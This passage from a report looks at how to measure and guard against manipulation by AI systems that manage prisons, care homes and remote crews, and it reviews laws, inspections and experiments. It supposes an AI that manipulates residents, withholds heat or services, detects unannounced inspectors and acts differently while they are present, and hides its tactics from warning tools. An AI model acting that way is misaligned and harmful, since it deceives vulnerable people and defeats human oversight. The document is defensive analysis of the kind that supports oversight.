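Measuring a community before and after an AI arrives can't separate the AI's effect from other changes, so it helps to compare the community with a similar one that has no AI. Suppose residents of a care home make six calls a week to their families before the AI arrives and four a year later. In a similar home without the AI, calls fall from six to five. Calls fell by one more in the home with the AI, so its estimated effect is one fewer call a week. This assumes that calls would have changed by the same amount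 in both homes without the AI, which is easier to believe if they had followed similar trends for years beforehand.

Michigan's pilot covers only some men's prisons, so others could serve as a comparison. But if officials chose prisons that were already unusually calm or violent, differences between the two groups might have nothing to do with the software.

Introducing the AI in phases makes the comparison fairer. A prison with four wings could bring it in one wing at a time, every three months, in an order drawn by lot. If outside contact fell in each wing just after the AI arrived, an unrelated cause could explain the pattern only if it happened to follow the same order, out of 24 possible orders. But prisoners on different wings talk to one another, which weakens the comparison, and once the last wing has the AI, no comparison group is left to reveal slower effects.

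Researchers can't divide a crew of twelve like this, so they would have to compare it with crews from other winters. The Concordia crew had no AI in charge, and its members still became more suspicious of one another, so the same change under a managing AI would be weak evidence that the AI caused it. Crews also differ a great deal, so detecting anything but a large effect could take many winters.

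Averages can hide an AI that targets a few people. If two of 100 residents stop making their usual six calls a week and the other 98 don't change, the average falls by only 0.12 calls. Researchers therefore also need to look at how each resident has changed. Li and colleagues warn that such safety monitoring can itself become unlimited surveillance. Counting calls is enough for a first check, and nobody needs to listen to them.

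Interviewing people after they leave should help, because they no longer depend on the AI, but the evidence that former residents report more is weak. In Beck and Johnson's study, 7.5 percent of former prisoners reported sexual abuse in state prison, while 4.8 percent of people still inside had done so in an earlier survey. But the former prisoners were describing an average of 39 months, compared with eight months for the people inside. When the researchers counted each stay in a prison separately, the rates were similar to those in the earlier survey. The former prisoners answered in private, but at parole offices while still under supervision, so some may have remained cautious.

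Interviews with people who have left will miss those who never leave, including many care-home residents. But people who do leave can check what the AI told them. If it said that a transfer was late because the other prison was full, a former prisoner can ask someone who was there. Interviewers will probably learn more by collecting specific claims like this than by asking whether the AI was manipulative, which people may not know.

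## Which safeguards exist, and what is known about whether they work?

Nobody has yet tested a safeguard on people living under a managing AI. But governments have written rules for parts of the problem, inspectors have decades of experience with prisons, and researchers have begun testing ways to protect people from manipulative chatbots. All of these approaches have weaknesses, many of which an operator could exploit without breaking a rule.

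### Rules written for prisons

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) sets out 30 principles for AI in prisons and probation, which together would rule out an AI that ran a whole prison. Under these principles, prisons should use AI only where strictly necessary, and to assist staff rather than replace them. Software may assess a prisoner's risk, but a suitable professional should make any decision that follows. Louisiana's parole rule would breach this last principle if the recommendation applied to that state.

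AI should also preserve good relations between staff and prisoners. It can help with appointments, treatment plans and remote diagnosis, but shouldn't replace face-to-face meetings with staff, doctors or family. This may be the most useful principle for preventing manipulation, because a prisoner who regularly sees a nurse in person can tell the nurse about the AI.

If a decision based on AI affects someone's human rights, the prison should provide a human review and an effective way to complain. Independent evaluators should check each system regularly, and its initial budget should account for the cost of these checks.

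The Council of Europe's principles on AI in prisons and probation are not binding. Nearly all of them use the word "should", and the right to complain depends on national law. They complement a more general convention on AI, which is legally binding on countries that join it (Wahl, 2024, *Council of Europe Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in Prisons and Probation*).

There is little evidence that prisons use the principles. EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations* summarises a webinar for prison services, where panellists suggested starting with a written AI policy. They acknowledged that experts had done most of the drafting and that countries varied widely in readiness. The summary gives no example of a prison that changed or dropped a system because of the principles.

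A governor could also follow these safeguards only on paper. He could name an officer as the responsible professional and give her 300 recommendations a day to approve. He could classify work shifts and cell moves as routine management that doesn't affect human rights, so that nobody would be entitled to a review of such decisions, which make up most of a prisoner's day.

### The call to keep AI out

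*A Line in the Sand*, a 2025 policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney from the Center for Justice Innovation in New York, calls for a moratorium on any AI in the criminal justice system that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. It also advises against using AI inside jails and prisons, because people there are so vulnerable and developers still struggle to control their models. Varshney works for IBM, and staff from Amazon, Microsoft and Meta took part in the meeting that led to the brief, so its view comes partly from within the industry.

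Adler and colleagues concede that it would be hard to win support for a moratorium, and Michigan has since begun its pilot. If a prison can't avoid AI altogether, they would limit it to tasks with little risk of harm, such as speeding up intake or planning for release. They would also require a trial on realistic data before any system went into use.

An operator could exploit the exception for low-risk tasks by installing a system for intake paperwork and then adding one small function a year. Even intake carries some risk, because prisons collect much of the information there that later affects a prisoner's security level. A complete ban would be easier to enforce, since an inspector would only have to establish whether the prison used AI at all. But it would also exclude useful tools such as translation, which the EuroPris panel recommended. A moratorium on AI in discipline and release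 decisions seems reasonable while the evidence is so thin, but denying prisoners translation tools is harder to justify.

### EU law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and two of its bans have applied since February 2025. According to *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the first applies when someone supplies or uses an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must also aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The second ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, with a similar harm condition. Many care-home residents clearly qualify as vulnerable, but a prisoner might have to argue that imprisonment is a social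 situation.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the first ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This matters if a managing AI learns from its reward to manipulate residents, because an investigator wouldn't need evidence that the operator ordered it.

The harm condition is a bigger obstacle. The resident whom an AI weaned off her outside friends says she is happier now, but her lawyer would have to show that she had suffered significant harm. The Act's preamble helps a little by recognising that harm can build up over time. The ban would be even less useful in the building where an AI prevents a protest by repairing one radiator, because the AI has deceived nobody and each of the other residents could complain only of a cold room.

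DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to its bans. A government might therefore try to avoid the bans by describing a prison's AI system as a counter-terrorism tool. The Act also lets each country decide how far to fine its own public authorities, which run most prisons.

The Act imposes further duties on "high-risk" systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. These were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was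 that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one.

Public authorities may have even longer, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for them. In the original Act, this date applied to systems already on the market when the duties began. If it still does, a prison service could gain more than two years by buying its system before then.

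The EU's strictest rules on automated management protect people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. The Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, bars a platform's automated systems from processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. The systems also may not collect data while someone isn't working or looking for work, or predict whether workers will exercise rights such as joining a union. The ban on such predictions would outlaw the threshold calculations that an AI could use to stop a protest before it starts.

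The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. Workers can get an explanation of a decision from a contact person with real authority, and the platform must answer most requests for a review within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the power to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another and may not monitor it.

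Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so nobody can yet know how well it works. CMS's *From gig to guarantee*, an undated law-firm article, reported that Hungary had taken no steps to do so. A platform could weaken the protections by having a manager approve dismissals without reading them, or by providing a private chat service so awkward that nobody uses it.

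The table shows which closed settings these laws appear to apply to. It is an interpretation of the texts, and a court would have to settle some of the answers.

| Setting | AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation | AI Act's high-risk duties | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison in the EU | Yes | Tools that predict reoffending, but probably not timetables or meals | No |
| Asylum camp in the EU | Yes | Tools that assess applicants or their right to essential benefits | No |
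| Care home in the EU | Yes | Some medical devices and decisions about public benefits, but not daily routine | Only staff who work through a platform |
| Polar station | Unclear outside EU territory | Tools that assign or monitor work, if the Act applies there | No |
| Space habitat | Unclear | Unclear | No |

A delivery rider, who can switch to another app, therefore has more protection from an automated manager than a prisoner, who can't leave. The AI Act has a similar gap. Its ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, protects prison officers but not prisoners. The directive would be a good model for a law on AIs that manage people, although prisons would need some exceptions to its rule on private conversations.

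### Unannounced visits

Written rights are more useful if someone checks how people in closed institutions are treated. Countries that join the UN's torture-prevention protocol (OPCAT) agree to let independent inspectors visit places of detention. The protocol came into force in 2006 and has more than 90 member countries, not including the United States. A UN subcommittee makes some visits, and each country must set up its own inspection body. Inspectors can choose which places to visit, see records and interview people in private, and national bodies often arrive unannounced.

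OPCAT covers any public or private place that people may not leave because an authority has ordered or allowed their detention. This includes prisons, closed migration centres, locked wards, and care homes whose residents may not go out. It wouldn't cover a polar crew, because the weather rather than an authority keeps them there.

The best evidence that prevention works comes from Richard Carver and Lisa Handley's *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). With local researchers, they assessed how common torture was in 16 countries between 1984 and 2014 and compared this with each country's preventive measures in law and in practice. Good practice during detention had the strongest link with less torture, including holding people only in official places, telling their families promptly, and letting them see a lawyer and a doctor. Prosecuting torturers had the next strongest link. Independent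 monitoring had a smaller but measurable effect, and unannounced visits and private interviews seemed to matter most. Complaints bodies had no measurable effect.

Countries' actions mattered much more than their legal commitments, so a well-written policy may not be enough to control a managing AI.

The study mainly concerns torture by police in the first hours or days of custody, whereas manipulation by an AI would be slower and leave no physical injuries. Countries that admit inspectors may also be improving for other reasons. Still, the results suggest that regular contact with family, a lawyer and a human doctor could protect residents more than an annual audit of the software.

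An operator can refuse to let inspectors in. Australia had joined the protocol, but officials in two states kept the UN subcommittee out of several facilities. The subcommittee suspended its visit in October 2022 and later cancelled the rest of it.

A managing AI could also behave differently while inspectors are present, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when their software detected an emissions test. If the AI ran the front gate, it would detect an unannounced visit before the inspectors reached the first wing. Inspectors should therefore ask for records from the weeks before they arrived and compare them with evidence the AI doesn't control, such as phone bills.

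### An outside channel that the AI can't read

A community can also limit an AI's power through its equipment, its budget and how it divides up jobs. Cockell's designs for liberty in space settlements use the same idea. One such measure is a phone line or postal service that lets residents reach a lawyer, inspector or doctor without the AI reading the message.

Prisons already promise confidential calls to lawyers, but the promise is hard to check. In 2015 The Intercept reported on a leaked database of more than 70 million call records from Securus, the company that later trained AI on prisoners' calls. The database included at least 14,000 recorded conversations between prisoners and lawyers. Securus said it had no evidence that it had recorded protected calls without the callers' knowledge and consent.

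An AI could learn a lot from who used a complaint line and when, even if it couldn't hear the calls. An operator could keep the calls private but put the phone in a room with a camera outside that records who goes in. The line is safest on separate equipment that an outside body owns and that residents also use for ordinary things, so that making a call doesn't mark anyone as a complainer.

### Complaints handled apart from supplies

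If one system handles both complaints and food, residents may fear that complaining will affect their meals. A separate complaints office could reduce this fear, provided the supply system cannot identify who complained. But Carver and Handley's results suggest that a complaints office achieves little by itself. It would also need the power to order a remedy, since people may keep quiet if they expect no result, as many did in the US Antarctic programme.

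Separation is also difficult in a small group. If a crew of twelve has one broken heater and the office asks about heaters, the AI can guess who complained. An operator could also understaff the office so badly that complaints took a year. Making food, heat and medicine fixed entitlements would help, because the AI would then have less to withhold. The court did this with basic comforts at Bryce Hospital in Alabama.

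### Manual operation of life support

If residents can run the air, water and heating without the AI, they could switch it off and would have less to fear from a threat to withdraw these services.

An accident on the Russian space station Mir shows both the risk and the value of manual control. In June 1997 Vasily Tsibliyev was steering a cargo ship towards the station by remote control when the ship hit and punctured one of the station's modules. He had last trained on the ground more than four months earlier, before launch. The crew then saved the station by hand, cutting the cables that ran through the damaged module's hatch and sealing the module off.

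An operator could defeat this safeguard without removing the manual controls, by cancelling the training or letting the AI redesign the plant until nobody else understood it. The best test is probably to disconnect the AI for a day at short notice and see whether people can cope. This takes time and carries some risk, which would give an operator a respectable reason to keep postponing it.

### A funded right to leave

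In many settings, a right to leave is of little use to residents who lack money for transport and somewhere to live. An operator could pay enough to cover both into a fund held by an outsider, and residents could claim the money without giving a reason. For a prisoner, the equivalent would be a right to move to a wing run by people rather than by AI.

The fund has to be large enough to pay for every member to leave at once. Suppose a crew has twelve members, a journey home costs $40,000 per person, and one member in ten usually wants to leave early. A fund based on the average cost would hold $48,000, enough for one journey. But if the AI starts treating the crew badly, all twelve may want to leave at once, which would cost $480,000.

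An operator could also misuse the fund to end a protest, as Foxconn did with its payments to recruits who left. A managing AI could encourage the likely organisers to take the money and leave, while keeping everyone else. It could also approve every request to leave but then delay departures by saying the next flight is full. During an Antarctic winter there may be no flights at all, so the crew would need other protection until spring.

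### Expiry dates on the AI's authority

An operator could give an AI authority for six months, after which people would take over again unless residents and an outside body agreed to renew it. A change to the AI's objective would end the authority early. Under this arrangement, the operator would have to justify keeping the AI, instead of residents having to justify removing it.

But expiry dates often fail to end a power. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 of the law's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Each renewal forced a debate, but Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until they lapsed in 2020.

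An operator could make renewal almost automatic by dismissing the staff who would otherwise take over. The expiry date is useful only if the operator also keeps enough trained people to run the community.

### Warning people during a conversation

Software could also warn residents when an AI is trying to manipulate them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat interface called DISARM. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on one of eight topics. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky decisions.

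Half the participants, chosen at random, used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the other half saw a notice that the chatbot might be manipulative. Labels then marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. This group could click to see the manipulative phrase, how it might influence them and what hidden aim it might serve.

Everyone rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. People without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, while people with them moved 3.3 points, 78 percent less. This is a large effect for a few labels, especially as the interface never told people how to respond.

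The warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot more than their willingness to follow its advice. Even with warnings, people offered no resistance in about 40 percent of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 percent. Smith and colleagues also worry that the warnings could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking. The experiment couldn't test whether people would rather have left, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

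DISARM's main weakness is that it didn't detect manipulation itself. Before writing each reply, the chatbot chose a tactic and a hidden aim, and the interface displayed that plan. When the researchers asked an AI model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers hardly agreed with those of the two human judges, who agreed only moderately with each other.

A real operator could withhold the AI's plans or train it to write innocent-looking ones, like the caring explanations that Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave for harmful advice. An operator could also leave the warnings on but set them to ignore its preferred tactic. Residents might then trust an unmarked message more than if there were no warnings at all. DISARM works only on conversations, so it would miss an AI that influenced people through their room temperature or work shifts.

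### Letting residents decide whether the AI may run

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that the people affected by an AI control the computing power it needs. Each person has a special currency to spend on supporting or opposing the AI's operation. If support exceeds opposition by a large enough margin, the AI's chips receive a digitally signed licence with a computing budget and an expiry date. The chips stop when the budget or the time runs out. Starting the AI requires at least as large a margin as continuing it, and a separate safety limit applies however much support the AI has.

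The formula favours a side with many contributors over a side with a few wealthy ones. Each side's support is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five supporters each spend 4 units, their support is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One opponent who spends 36 units has a support of only 36, even though the five supporters spent only 20 units in total.

This would stop a rich operator from buying the result, but it does little for a small group that the AI treats badly. Suppose an AI manipulates two of 100 residents, and the other 98 each spend 1 unit to keep the AI. Their support is 98², or 9,604. The two victims would each have to spend 2,401 units to match that total.

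The AI could also influence the vote, which Chandra and colleagues call the central open problem. If all 100 residents spend 1 unit each, with 40 in favour and 60 against, support minus opposition is 40² − 60², or −2,000. If the AI persuades ten opponents to change sides, the difference becomes zero, which could keep the AI running if the rules required no positive margin. The proposal reduces the danger by basing compensation for harm on verified outcomes instead of opinions, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm.

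So far the proposal is only a mathematical model. Its main theorem assumes that people know one another's preferences, which is unlikely where residents hide their opinions. Chandra and colleagues also limit the proposal to agents whose effects people can reverse, so an AI that controlled a habitat's air would be a poor candidate. They want the stop to be a pause for review, not an instant kill switch.

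An operator could take over the scheme by holding the key that signs the licences, or by deciding who gets to vote. For example, if a prison counted officers, suppliers and local taxpayers as affected people, they might easily outnumber the prisoners.

### Developers' own rules

Most operators would probably build a managing AI on a model from a large developer, and some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets an operator restrict what Claude does for users but not turn it against their basic interests. Claude should not manipulate users, for example through threats or false urgency, and should tell them what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a warning sign. The 2025 versions of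 OpenAI's Model Spec likewise told its models not to steer users to pursue an agenda of the models' own.

These rules are useful because they apply inside the system, where inspectors rarely look. But training is an imperfect way to make a model follow them. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the AI sometimes used manipulative techniques even when researchers had told it not to deceive anyone.

The rules also mainly protect users, and residents may not count as users. If an officer asks the AI which prisoners to move, the officer is the user. The model should treat the prisoners decently, but it isn't working for them. Luna, which ran on a Claude model, didn't tell job applicants that it was an AI, and they weren't its customers or its employer either.

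An operator that disliked one model's rules could choose another model. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models, but some of its specialised models don't fully follow it. An operator could also download an open model and retrain it. Williams and colleagues found that retraining can quickly undo a model's safety training. A purchasing contract could forbid such retraining and require the AI to treat residents as users. Residents would need the right to enforce the contract themselves, because the operator would be a party to it.
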